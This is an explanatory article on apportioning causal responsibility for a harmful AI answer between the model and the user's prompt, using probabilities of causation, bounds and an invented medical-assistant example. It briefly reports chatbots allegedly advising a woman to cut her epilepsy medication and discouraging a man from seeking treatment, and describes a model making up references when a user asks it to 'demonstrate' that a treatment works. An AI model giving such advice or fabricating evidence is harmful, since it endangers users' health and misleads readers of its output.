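# Dividing responsibility for a harmful AI output between the model and the prompt using probabilities of causation

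## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

When an AI model gives a harmful answer, its developer can blame the prompt, and the user or the person harmed can blame the model. Courts now hear both arguments. OpenAI attributed a teenager's suicide to "misuse" of its chatbot, ChatGPT (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). The family of a woman who died of a seizure blames ChatGPT for coaching her to reduce her dose of epilepsy medication (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*).

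Both the model and the prompt can contribute to a harmful output. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes a user who asks a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works and then presents the answer as a neutral review of the evidence. If the model complies by making up references, it contributes to the problem, and so does the user who framed the task deceptively. It is much harder to determine whether a particular answer would still have been harmful with a better model or a more ordinary prompt.

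Statisticians have worked on questions of this form for decades, mostly for drugs and workplace exposures. Their tools, called probabilities of causation, measure how likely it is that a factor was necessary for an outcome, sufficient for it, or both. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended them to two factors acting on the same person, with smoking and asbestos as the main example. A flawed model and a bad prompt can be treated as two such factors acting on the same output.

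### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a medical assistant. All the numbers that follow are invented.

The model factor is present (Z = 1) when a conversation runs on a version of the model that lacks a safeguard for catching symptoms in need of urgent care. The reference model has this safeguard (Z = 0). The prompt factor is present (M = 1) when the user writes an adverse prompt, one that plays the symptoms down, for instance by adding that a friend thinks they are nothing. An ordinary prompt reports the symptoms without such a remark (M = 0). The harm (Y = 1) is an answer that contains dangerous medical advice.

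| Model | Prompt | Conversations | Harm rate | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard present (Z = 0) | Ordinary (M = 0) | 400,000 | 0.1% | 400 |
| Safeguard missing (Z = 1) | Ordinary (M = 0) | 400,000 | 0.5% | 2,000 |
| Safeguard present (Z = 0) | Adverse (M = 1) | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| Safeguard missing (Z = 1) | Adverse (M = 1) | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |

Each side can build a case from this table with correct arithmetic. The developer points out that even without the safeguard, ordinary prompts led to harm in only 1 in 200 conversations, and that adverse prompts made harm twenty times as frequent. The user replies that with the safeguard, the same adverse prompts led to harm in 1 in 50 conversations, and that removing it made harm five times as frequent.

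### One conversation, four potential outcomes

In one conversation from the last row, a user describes a tight chest and mentions that a friend thinks it is nothing, and the model without the safeguard advises waiting until Monday. What caused that advice depends on what the model would have answered under other conditions. Statisticians write these possibilities as potential outcomes, one for each combination of model and prompt. Y₁₁ is the outcome with both factors present, the missing safeguard and the friend's remark. Y₀₁ is the outcome for the same prompt with the safeguard restored, Y₁₀ is the outcome without the remark but with the safeguard still missing, and Y₀₀ is the outcome with neither factor.

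We observe only that Y₁₁ = 1 in the log of this conversation. Each of the other three values could be 0 or 1, so eight patterns fit the log.

This gap separates questions about the past from questions about policy. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains it with a woman called Ann who has a headache. In a large trial, 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without. Before Ann decides whether to take aspirin, those two rates are all she needs. Once she has taken it and recovered, she knows both events happened but not whether the aspirin caused the recovery. To know that, she would need to know whether she would have recovered without aspirin, which nobody can observe. The company in the example is like Ann before she decides. If the rates measure the safeguard's effect, the company knows that restoring the safeguard would cut harm on adverse prompts from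 10% to 2%, which is enough to act on. The man with the tight chest is like Ann after she recovers, when the open question is whether one known event caused another.

A potential outcome also has no definite meaning until the analyst fixes the reference condition with which the actual model or prompt is compared. Ann might have taken no aspirin, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head, and Dawid and colleagues point out that the question becomes precise only once the analyst picks one of these alternatives. Here the comparison is with one particular safeguard and one particular wording of the same symptoms, and a different safeguard would give a different Y₀₁.

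The set-up rests on two more assumptions, and neither fits AI perfectly. The first is that the potential outcomes are fixed before anyone learns which one will occur. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next. The second, which Luo and colleagues state explicitly, is that neither factor influences the other. That seems reasonable for a single question and answer, but in a long conversation the model's earlier replies affect what the user types next, so the model partly determines the "prompt factor".

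### Observing and intervening

The table gives the rates observed among people who chose their own prompts. To make a causal claim, we need the rates we would have seen if someone had assigned the model and the prompt, and these can differ widely from the observed rates.

Suppose people who play down their symptoms are more likely to have unusual emergencies, which are harder for any model. The 2% rate on adverse prompts would then come partly from the friend's remark and partly from the harder cases. If the same 100,000 users had written ordinary prompts, the safeguarded model might have erred in 1% of their conversations, compared with the 0.1% seen among everyone else. The remark would then account for one percentage point of harm, not the 1.9 points obtained by naively comparing the two groups. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when the cases with and without a factor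 differ in some other way that affects the harm.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, invented an extreme case of a lawsuit over a drug. In the drug trial, where the experimenters decide who gets the drug, 16 in 1,000 patients die with it and 14 in 1,000 die without it. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. The drug looks protective in this second group because terminally ill patients avoid it.

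No confounding means that the pair (Z, M) is independent of the four potential outcomes (Y₀₀, Y₀₁, Y₁₀, Y₁₁). If this holds, each observed rate equals the rate an intervention would produce, and 10% is the share of all conversations that would be harmful if every one had both factors. Whether it holds depends partly on what the analyst knows. Dawid and colleagues note that an onlooker who sees Ann reach for the aspirin may infer that her headache is bad, which Ann already knows. Similarly, a court that knows only that a user wrote an adverse prompt learns something from it about the user's condition, but a reviewer with the full medical history does not.

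Researchers can easily intervene on a chatbot's prompt. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had made light of the symptoms. In borderline cases, where doctors could defend either of two levels of urgency, adding a remark that made light of the symptoms raised the share of responses with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. The cases were otherwise identical, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the rise.

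An experiment like this still measures the effect of its own prompts in its own format. The tool had to choose one of four urgency levels, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests accounts for part of the measured failure. So the wording that researchers hold constant is also a prompt factor, and real users word their prompts differently.

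### What the rates leave open

Even if the invented example has no confounding, so the four rates are as good as they can be, they don't settle the case of the man with the tight chest.

Of the 100,000 conversations with an adverse prompt and no safeguard, 10,000 ended in dangerous advice. With the safeguard, 2,000 of the 100,000 would have. Nobody knows how many of those 2,000 are among the 10,000. The two columns below show the extreme possibilities, and both match the observed rates exactly.

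| Conversations that would be harmful | Full overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the safeguard | 2,000 | 0 |
| Only without the safeguard | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Only with the safeguard | 0 | 2,000 |
| Never | 90,000 | 88,000 |

With full overlap, the safeguard would have prevented 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful answers, so the chance that it would have prevented any given one is 80%. With no overlap it would have prevented all of them, and the chance is 100%. Every value in between is possible too. Statisticians say that the data bound the quantity, here between 80% and 100%, but do not identify it, which would mean fixing it to a single value. (Ann's aspirin gives wider bounds, 60% to 100%.)

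Collecting more conversations would reduce sampling error but would not narrow this interval, which exists because we never see the same conversation under two conditions. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the general point that even the best possible data on how a factor affects groups leave an irreducible uncertainty about whether it caused a given outcome, in addition to any sampling error.

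The interval narrows to a single value under monotonicity, the assumption that a factor never prevents harm in any individual case. For two factors, this requires Y₀₀ ≤ Y₀₁ ≤ Y₁₁ and Y₀₀ ≤ Y₁₀ ≤ Y₁₁ in every conversation. The table's third row must then be zero, because if a conversation is harmful only with the safeguard, removing the safeguard would prevent harm. Only the full-overlap column remains, so the answer is exactly 80%.

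The assumption that the suspected cause never prevents the harm is nearly always believable for asbestos, but less so for a chatbot. A safeguard might misfire by replacing a plain instruction to call an ambulance with a vague line about seeing a professional, and then the version without it would have given better advice. The experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues hints at a similar problem with prompts. In the borderline cases, 40 recommendations shifted, 32 of them after a reassuring remark. Only 21 of the 40 moved towards less urgent care, so at least 11 of the 32 moved towards more urgent care, the opposite of what one would expect from "my friend says it's nothing". Some of that may be random variation, and nearly all of the 32 stayed within acceptable limits, so this doesn't show that a bad prompt ever prevented a harm. It does make the assumption look strong, since it must hold in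 every conversation.

Harm rates can refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. If the safeguarded model had the higher harm rate, and there were no confounding, monotonicity would be false. Luo and colleagues treat rates that rise in the right order as empirical support for the assumption. This seems to give the rates too much weight, because they also rise in that order in the no-overlap column, where the assumption fails in 2,000 conversations.

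Sometimes the rates are extreme enough that no such assumption is needed. In one of the test cases, a 27-year-old mentions having thought about taking a lot of pills. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool displayed its crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only the symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory and examination results. If a missing banner counts as the harm, the harm rate is 0% without the results and 100% with them. Only one overlap is possible at these rates, so apart from the sampling error in 32 responses, the added results made the difference every time.

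### The output and the injury

The discussion so far concerns only the text the model produced. The injury comes later and depends on what the person did with that text. In a lawsuit against OpenAI described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, a man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism. With access to the same model, an investigator can resubmit his questions, change a sentence, switch on a safeguard and count the bad answers. But the investigator can't repeat the man's response to see whether better advice would have taken him to a hospital in time.

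People often ignore advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports an experiment in which participants judged how urgent a medical case was, consulted a symptom-checking app and then judged again. When they had been right and the app was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 21 of 29 cases. When they had been wrong and the app was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 63 of 170. The first sample is small, and people may decide differently about their own symptoms than about a case on paper. But if people behave at all like this, many of the 10,000 dangerous answers in the example hurt nobody, and some users who did come to harm would have stayed at home whatever the assistant told them. Proving that the missing safeguard caused the output is therefore only part of proving that it caused the injury.

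### Three questions that need separate answers

OpenAI told the court in the teenager's case that the harm was "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part" by his misuse, as quoted by Futurism. That phrase combines several questions that the statistics treat separately.

One question is whether a given factor was a cause, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without it. Under monotonicity and no confounding, the missing safeguard has an 80% probability of being a cause in a harmful conversation with both factors. The same calculation gives 95% for the adverse prompt, because at most 500 of the 10,000 harmful answers would have occurred with ordinary prompts. The two probabilities can add up to 175% because the causes don't exclude each other. For example, both smoking and pollution may have caused the cancer of a smoker who lives beside a polluted road.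 Dawid and colleagues therefore warn against speaking of "the cause" of an outcome.

Under the counterfactual definition, evidence that the developer caused the harm does not by itself show that the user didn't. People don't always reason this way. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro (2026) found that participants judged the developer highly causal, and that this reduced the causal role they assigned to the human user but not the one they assigned to the AI.

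Two single-factor figures don't directly show whether both factors were needed. In some conversations, the harm occurs only when the safeguard is missing and the prompt is adverse, so fixing either would have prevented it. In others, either factor alone would have been enough, so each party can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without its contribution. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) addresses the probability that the two factors interacted to produce the harm, given that it occurred.

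These probabilities don't determine how much responsibility each party should bear. A developer and a user might agree about all four potential outcomes of a conversation and still disagree about the split. Luo and colleagues address this by separating the causal pattern from the rule that turns it into shares. For a cancer that needed both smoking and asbestos, their basic rule gives each factor half. Another rule gives asbestos 60%, for settings where people judge negligent exposure at work more blameworthy than smoking. The incidence rates are the same under both rules, and Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to the legal or practical context.

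## How far data can show that one factor was necessary or sufficient

The simplest way to use probabilities of causation is to examine one factor while holding the other fixed. An analyst can look only at adverse prompts to examine the missing safeguard, or only at the model without the safeguard to examine the prompt. X = 1 means the factor being examined was present, and X = 0 means it was absent. Each case then has two potential outcomes instead of four, Y₁ with the factor and Y₀ without it.

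The probability of necessity is PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Among cases where the factor was present and harm occurred, such as that of the man with the tight chest, it is the share that would have been harmless without the factor.

The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), is the share of cases with neither the factor nor a harmful output in which adding the factor would have made the output harmful.

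The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0), is the share of all cases, whatever happened in them, in which harm would occur with the factor but not without it.

### Eight unknowns and six equations

No record contains both Y₁ and Y₀ for the same case, so nobody can count these shares directly. Tian and Pearl instead list every possible kind of case and work out which mixtures fit the data. There are eight kinds, because a case either had the factor or did not, and it follows one of four patterns. Each letter below is the unknown share of all cases that belong to one kind.

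| Pattern | Factor was present | Factor was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with or without the factor | a₁ | a₀ |
| Harm only with the factor | b₁ | b₀ |
| Harm only without the factor | c₁ | c₀ |
| No harm either way | d₁ | d₀ |

Two sources of data restrict the eight shares. Observational data, such as usage logs, come from cases where nobody assigned the factor. They give the share of all cases that had the factor and were harmful (h₁) or safe (s₁), and the share that lacked it and were harmful (h₀) or safe (s₀). A case that had the factor shows its Y₁, and a case that lacked it shows its Y₀, so:

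a₁ + b₁ = h₁ and c₁ + d₁ = s₁

a₀ + c₀ = h₀ and b₀ + d₀ = s₀

Experimental data come from cases where an investigator assigned the factor. They give the harm rate if every case had the factor (r₁) and the harm rate if none did (r₀):

a₁ + b₁ + a₀ + b₀ = r₁

a₁ + c₁ + a₀ + c₀ = r₀

In this notation, PN is b₁/h₁, PS is b₀/s₀ and PNS is b₁ + b₀. The six equations are too few to determine the eight unknowns, so one share remains free among the cases that had the factor and another among those that lacked it.

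Linear programming then gives the highest and lowest possible PN by maximising and minimising a linear expression subject to linear equations, with no share below zero. Tian and Pearl solved this problem with software that returns formulas instead of numbers. The resulting bounds are sharp, meaning that each end of the interval is the PN of some mixture that fits the data, so narrowing the interval requires more data or more assumptions.

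The bounds on PN are also easy to derive by hand. Subtract h₀ from r₀, and what remains is a₁ + c₁, the cases that had the factor and would have been harmful without it. PN depends on how many of these are in a₁, since those are the harmful cases that removing the factor would not have saved. At most, all of them are, so a₁ cannot exceed r₀ − h₀. At the other extreme, as many as possible are in c₁, which cannot exceed s₁, so a₁ is at least r₀ − h₀ − s₁. Since b₁ = h₁ − a₁, this gives:

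(h₁ + h₀ − r₀) / h₁ ≤ PN ≤ (1 − r₀ − s₀) / h₁

The left side counts as 0 if it falls below 0, and the right side counts as 1 if it rises above 1. The rate r₁ does not appear because, for a harmful case that had the factor, we already know what happened with it and are missing only what would have happened without it.

The same argument for the cases that lacked the factor gives:

(r₁ − h₁ − h₀) / s₀ ≤ PS ≤ (r₁ − h₁) / s₀

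The lower bound on PNS is the largest of 0, r₁ − r₀, h₁ + h₀ − r₀ and r₁ − h₁ − h₀. The upper bound is the smallest of r₁, 1 − r₀, h₁ + s₀ and r₁ − r₀ + s₁ + h₀.

Combining experimental and observational data can narrow the bounds considerably. In an invented vaccine example from Li and Pearl (2022), *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, the experiment alone puts the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) between 5% and 52%, and adding observational data narrows this to between 33% and 41%. The gain depends on people's own choices being related to how they would respond. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, point out that if the factor is independent of the response pattern, as in a randomised trial, the observational data add nothing to the experimental rates.

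### What the assumptions contribute

If there is no confounding, the harm rates in the log equal the experimental ones, and the bounds become much simpler. PNS lies between r₁ − r₀ (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of r₁ and 1 − r₀. Dividing both bounds by r₁ gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by 1 − r₀ gives the bounds on PS.

Monotonicity rules out the third row of the table, so c₁ and c₀ are both zero and a₁ equals r₀ − h₀. PN, PS and PNS then each take a single value, at the lower end of their intervals. Assuming monotonicity therefore gives the lowest figures the data allow, which are the most favourable to whoever is accountable for the factor. The developer in the running example has reason to argue for monotonicity, because it puts PN at 80% instead of something higher.

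Combined data also allow a stricter check on monotonicity than the two experimental rates alone. If the factor never prevents harm, the overall harm rate in the log must lie between r₀ and r₁. If it lies outside that range, either monotonicity is false or the log and the experiment cover different populations.

Tian and Pearl summarise what an analyst can learn about PN in a table, which in words comes to this:

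| Assumptions | Experiment only | Observational data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding and monotonicity | Single value | Single value | Single value |
| No confounding | Interval | Interval | Interval |
| Monotonicity | Nothing | Nothing | Single value |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Interval |

"Nothing" means that PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1. When there may be confounding, even a perfect experiment cannot narrow this range by itself, because it measures the effect of the factor across everyone. PN concerns only people who had the factor through their own choice or circumstances and then came to harm. Without data on who those people are, we cannot tell how they differ from everyone else.

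### Relative risk and its correction

Epidemiologists usually report the relative risk, RR, which is the observed harm rate with the factor divided by the observed rate without it. Under no confounding, the lower bound on PN is:

PN ≥ (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = 1 − 1/RR

The middle expression, the excess risk ratio, is the harm rate with the factor minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with it. A relative risk of 5 gives PN ≥ 80%, and a relative risk of 2 gives PN ≥ 50%, which is why courts have often used a relative risk above two as a threshold. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, credit this lower bound on PN to a 1989 paper by Robins and Greenland.

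A relative risk of 1.5 shows that PN is at least 33%, but people often misread it as showing that PN is below 50%. When harm is rare, the upper bound on PN is usually 100%, so a low relative risk does not rule out a PN above 50%.

With confounding, the excess risk ratio can be wrong in either direction. Tian and Pearl derive a correction which, under monotonicity, gives the exact value:

PN = excess risk ratio + (observed harm rate without the factor − r₀) / h₁

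In the running example, 500,000 conversations used the model without the safeguard. Harm occurred in 10% of those with an adverse prompt and 0.5% of those with an ordinary one, so the excess risk ratio for the prompt is 95%. Suppose again that people who play down their symptoms have harder cases, so that 2,500 of their 100,000 conversations would have been harmful even with ordinary prompts. If everyone had written ordinary prompts, there would have been 4,500 harmful answers, so r₀ is 0.9%. The correction is (0.5% − 0.9%) / 2%, or −20 percentage points, and PN falls from 95% to 75%.

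An error of 0.4 points in the harm rate has become an error of 20 points in PN because calculating PN involves dividing by h₁, the share of all conversations that had the factor and ended in harm. This share is small whenever the harm is rare, so small amounts of confounding matter much more for attribution than for estimating the average effect.

An analyst who expects some confounding can assume a cap on it. Watson and Beckers derive bounds for the case where each person's chance of having the factor differs from the average by no more than a chosen amount. They tested this on a model fitted to data from a job-search programme, where they knew the right cap, and the intervals narrowed by about 40%. Outside such a test nobody knows the right cap, and a cap that is too tight can give an interval that excludes the true value.

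### The drug lawsuit

Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit shows how far the excess risk ratio can mislead. Mr A chose to take the drug and died, and his side sues the manufacturer. In the trial, 16 per 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 per 1,000 died without it. Outside the trial, the deaths per 1,000 were 2 among users and 28 among non-users.

The manufacturer relies on the trial, which gives an excess risk ratio of (1.6% − 1.4%) / 1.6%, or 12.5%. That looks like weak evidence that the drug killed any particular person. The plaintiff replies that the trial describes all patients, whereas Mr A chose the drug and then died.

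The combined data settle the question in the plaintiff's favour. Suppose 2,000 patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and half took it. If none had taken it, the trial's death rate without the drug, 14 in 1,000, implies that 28 would have died. But 28 of the non-users died, which accounts for all the expected deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. PN is therefore 100%, without assuming monotonicity.

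The trial gives such a different figure because it includes terminally ill patients, who die with or without the drug. They account for most of the deaths in both arms, which makes the drug's contribution look small. Outside the trial, these patients avoid the drug, so the drug caused every death among its users there.

The same data illustrate PS. Mr B did not take the drug, survived, and wonders whether to start. If all 2,000 patients had taken it, the trial implies that 32 would have died. Two of these are users, so the other 30 are non-users. If those 30 include all 28 non-users who died without the drug, only 2 of the 972 surviving non-users would have died with it. If they include none of the 28, then 30 of the 972 would have died. Mr B's risk is therefore between 0.2% and 3.1%. The trial's 1.6% is not the right figure for him because he belongs to a group that avoided the drug and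 survived.

Tian and Pearl call these numbers "obviously contrived", and the result is fragile. Suppose the trial had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14. The expected deaths would rise to 30, both deaths among users might have happened anyway, and PN could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 13 per 1,000, the expected deaths would fall to 26, fewer than the 28 that occurred, so the two studies would be inconsistent. If each arm of the trial had 1,000 patients, chance would typically move the count by three or four. A real court could not get certainty from a trial that small, although the reasoning would be just as valid with better data.

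### The missing safeguard and the adverse prompt

Without confounding, the simple bounds apply to the running example. Each factor can be examined with the other present or absent, which gives four comparisons.

| Factor | Held fixed | Harm rate with / without | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguard | Adverse prompt | 10% / 2% | 80–100% | 8.2–10.2% |
| Missing safeguard | Ordinary prompt | 0.5% / 0.1% | 80–100% | 0.4–0.5% |
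| Adverse prompt | Safeguard missing | 10% / 0.5% | 95–100% | 9.5–10.1% |
| Adverse prompt | Safeguard present | 2% / 0.1% | 95–100% | 1.9–2.0% |

For the top row, PNS is between 10% − 2% = 8% and 10%. Dividing PNS by the 10% harm rate gives PN. PS is calculated from the 98,000 conversations with an adverse prompt and a working safeguard that ended safely. Removing the safeguard would have made between 8,000 and 10,000 of them harmful, so PS is between 8.2% and 10.2%.

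So the missing safeguard has a high PN and a low PS. In conversations that went wrong without the safeguard, having it would very probably have prevented the harm. In conversations that went well with it, removing it would seldom have caused harm. Similarly, locking a back door would have stopped most of the burglars who came in through it, but leaving it unlocked leads to no burglary on most nights because no burglar tries it. A dangerous answer also requires more than a missing safeguard, such as symptoms that really are urgent.

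The developer's argument that the model without the safeguard fails in only 1 in 200 ordinary conversations bears on sufficiency. It is a fair point about how dangerous the model is in general, and PS matters to anyone deciding whether to release it, but the argument has little bearing on whether the missing safeguard caused a harm that has already happened. The two safeguard rows have the same PN, although harm is twenty times rarer with ordinary prompts, because the lower bound on PN depends on the ratio of the harm rates with and without the safeguard, while PS depends mainly on the difference between them.

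### Narrowing the interval with more information

An interval of 80% to 100% may be too wide for some purposes, and the simplest way to narrow it is to record more about each case. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations with an adverse prompt and no safeguard involve an unusual emergency. The overall harm rates with and without the safeguard are unchanged, but we now know them for emergencies and other conversations separately.

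| Conversations | Number | Harmful without safeguard | Harmful with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual emergency | 5,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 |
| All others | 95,000 | 5,500 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Among the 5,000 emergencies, 4,500 would be harmful without the safeguard and 2,000 with it. The sum, 6,500, exceeds the number of emergencies by 1,500, so at least 1,500 conversations must be harmful either way. The safeguard would therefore have prevented at most 8,500 of the 10,000 harmful answers, and PN lies between 80% and 85%. This method requires only that the factor does not affect the recorded characteristic. The type of emergency meets this requirement because the safeguard cannot change what is wrong with the patient.

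Real records are rarely this complete. A company might have one dataset that links harm to age and another that links it to medical history, but none covering both. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) add each piece of knowledge to Tian and Pearl's linear program as a constraint. The analyst needs only part of the causal diagram, the chart of which variables affect which.

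Xie and Li tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated distributions for each number of characteristics. With one recorded characteristic, the average width of the PNS interval fell from 21 to 16 percentage points. With six characteristics in separate datasets, it fell from 40 to 32, and the most useful characteristic alone brought it down to 32.5. For a company deciding what to log, one variable that strongly predicts harm looks more valuable than several weak ones.

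Knowing the intermediate steps between cause and outcome can also narrow the interval. In Xie and Li's simulations with one confounder and one such step, the interval's average width fell from 28 points to 24 with the confounder alone and to 23 with both. But the intermediate step makes the optimization problem nonlinear, so a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The interval it reports could then be too narrow, which is a serious fault in evidence.

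Before 2026, researchers had extended the bounds beyond factors that are either present or absent. This matters because a company may ship several versions of a safeguard and users can play down symptoms to different degrees. Shu and Li have since proved that a single formula gives the sharp bounds for causes and outcomes with any finite number of values. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) adds recorded characteristics to such bounds. In its invented example, a company sells a diabetes drug that people take regularly, occasionally or never. The paper bounds the share of people who would stay healthy with regular use, develop prediabetes with occasional use and develop diabetes with none. The upper bound is 55.1% without data on family history and 3.3% with it.

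### When the outcome is partly random

Tian and Pearl's derivation assumes fixed potential outcomes, which a language model that samples its words does not have. Watson and Beckers show that the bounds that do not assume monotonicity stay the same when outcomes are partly random, so the 80% to 100% interval still holds.

Monotonicity is harder to satisfy when outcomes are random, because it then requires that in every conversation harm is either certain with the factor or impossible without it. A conversation that goes wrong in 30% of runs without the safeguard and 5% of runs with it would violate the assumption, even though the safeguard clearly helps. Watson and Beckers propose a weaker version, in which the factor never lowers the chance of harm in any case. This version gives an interval whose lower end is the exact value obtained under monotonicity. For the missing safeguard under adverse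 prompts, the interval runs from 80% to 99.6%, so for a harm this rare the weaker assumption does almost nothing to narrow the range.

Another way to get a single number is to assume that Y₁ and Y₀ are independent among cases with the same recorded characteristics, an assumption Tian and Wu (2024) consider in *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation*. If the company records no characteristics, PN is the chance of no harm with the safeguard, which is 98%. If it records whether there was an unusual emergency, as in the table above, PN drops to 82%. Monotonicity gives 80% in both cases.

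These figures come from the same harm rates, so an expert witness who offers a single number should say which assumption produced it. Tian and Wu find that assuming independence gives more precise estimates than assuming monotonicity, but that precision isn't evidence that independence holds. Independence looks doubtful if the company has recorded little about each case, since whatever makes a conversation hard for one version of the model probably makes it hard for the other.

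### How many cases are enough

All of these calculations treat the harm rates as known. In practice, analysts estimate them from samples, so the ends of the interval are uncertain too. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases are needed using the delta method, a standard way to work out how errors in estimated rates carry through a formula. With this method, estimating the PNS bounds to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 1,921 experimental and 1,921 observational cases. An earlier method required 6,147 of each.

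The 1,921 figure allows for the worst case, where the rates are near 50%. In two simulated models, fewer than 300 cases were enough to bring the average error below 5 points, a looser standard than 95% confidence.

A margin of 5 points is too wide to be of much use in the running example, where PNS for the missing safeguard is at least 8% and at most 10%. PN is harder to estimate because its formula divides by the rate of harmful cases. Applying the delta method to 1 − 1/RR, the company would need about 3,600 conversations with each version of the model to estimate PN's lower bound of 80% to within 5 points if the prompts are adverse. With ordinary prompts, where harm is twenty times rarer, it would need about 74,000 with each.

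## When both factors are necessary: the possible response types

In harmful conversations with both factors, the PNs of the missing safeguard and the adverse prompt add up to at least 175%, so they can't be shares of a whole. The excess comes from conversations that needed both factors, which count towards both PNs. *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence in epidemiology* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives an example in which 1,000 people smoke and work with asbestos, and 35 of them get lung cancer. Of these cancers, 21 needed both exposures, 9 needed only smoking, 4 needed only asbestos and 1 would have occurred anyway. Removing smoking would have prevented 30 cancers and removing asbestos would have prevented 25. These add up to 55, more than the 35 cancers that occurred, because the 21 that needed both exposures are counted twice.

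In either-enough conversations, by contrast, each factor alone would have produced the harm. These conversations count towards neither PN, because changing only one factor would not have prevented the harm. If every harmful conversation were like this, both PNs would be zero, even though changing the model and the prompt together would have prevented every harm. So low PNs for both factors do not show that the factors were harmless.

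### The sixteen types

To separate these cases, we have to consider all four potential outcomes of a conversation at once. Each can be 0 or 1, which gives 2⁴ = 16 response types. Miettinen's *Causal and preventive interdependence* (1982) defined "synergism" as the existence of cases in which both factors are needed for the effect. Pearce and Greenland credit Greenland and Poole's *Invariants and noninvariants in the concept of interdependent effects* (1988) with the systematic analysis of all 16 types.

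Six of the types are compatible with monotonicity. The digits in the table give Y₀₀, Y₀₁, Y₁₀ and Y₁₁ in that order, where the first subscript is the model factor and the second is the prompt factor. The examples use the man with the tight chest.

| Type | Outcomes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 0000 | Both versions of the model send him to hospital, whatever he writes |
| Both-needed | 0001 | The friend's remark misleads the model, and the safeguard would have caught the error |
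| Model-only | 0011 | Without the safeguard the model misses the danger however he words it, and with the safeguard it never does |
| Prompt-only | 0101 | The remark misleads both versions, and without it both answer safely |
| Either-enough | 0111 | The remark would mislead even the safeguarded model, and the model without the safeguard would err even without the remark |
| Always harmful | 1111 | The symptoms are so unusual that both versions err on either wording |

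In the other ten types, at least one factor prevents harm under some condition.

| Outcomes | Harm occurs | How this could happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0010 | Only with an ordinary prompt and no safeguard | The model misses the plain report, but the remark leads it to ask a useful question |
| 0100 | Only with an adverse prompt and the safeguard | The remark makes the safeguard misfire |
| 0110 | With exactly one factor | Each factor does harm by itself, but together they cancel out |
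| 1000 | Only with neither factor | The safeguard misfires, but only on the plain report |
| 1001 | With both factors or neither | The safeguard misfires on the plain report but catches the error that the remark causes |
| 1010 | Whenever the prompt is ordinary | The remark makes both versions more careful |
| 1011 | Except with an adverse prompt and the safeguard | The model always errs, and the safeguard reacts only to reassuring remarks |
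| 1100 | Whenever the safeguard is present | The safeguard replaces a good answer with a vague one |
| 1101 | Except with an ordinary prompt and no safeguard | The safeguard spoils the answer to the plain report, and the remark misleads both versions |
| 1110 | Except with both factors | Only the combination happens to give a safe answer |

If a logged conversation had both factors and was harmful, its response type cannot end in 0. That leaves eight types, and monotonicity rules out three of them (1001, 1011 and 1101).

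These labels depend on which condition we choose as the reference, as Greenland and Poole point out. If we called the presence of the safeguard the factor, instead of its absence, the both-needed type would be a conversation in which the prompt would cause harm but the safeguard blocks it. That fits Miettinen's definition of "antagonism", in which one factor can block what the other would do by itself. The four potential outcomes are the same under both descriptions.

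### One unknown number

If there is no confounding and monotonicity holds, each of the four harm rates is the sum of the proportions of certain response types. In the rates' subscripts, the first digit refers to the model and the second to the prompt, so r₀₁ is the harm rate with the safeguard and an adverse prompt.

r₀₀ = always harmful

r₀₁ = always harmful + either-enough + prompt-only

r₁₀ = always harmful + either-enough + model-only

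r₁₁ = always harmful + either-enough + prompt-only + model-only + both-needed

There are four equations and five unknowns, so we need one more number. Luo and colleagues use ν, the probability that harm would occur with each factor alone, P(Y₀₁ = 1, Y₁₀ = 1). This is the combined share of the either-enough and always-harmful types. Once we choose ν, every other share follows by subtraction.

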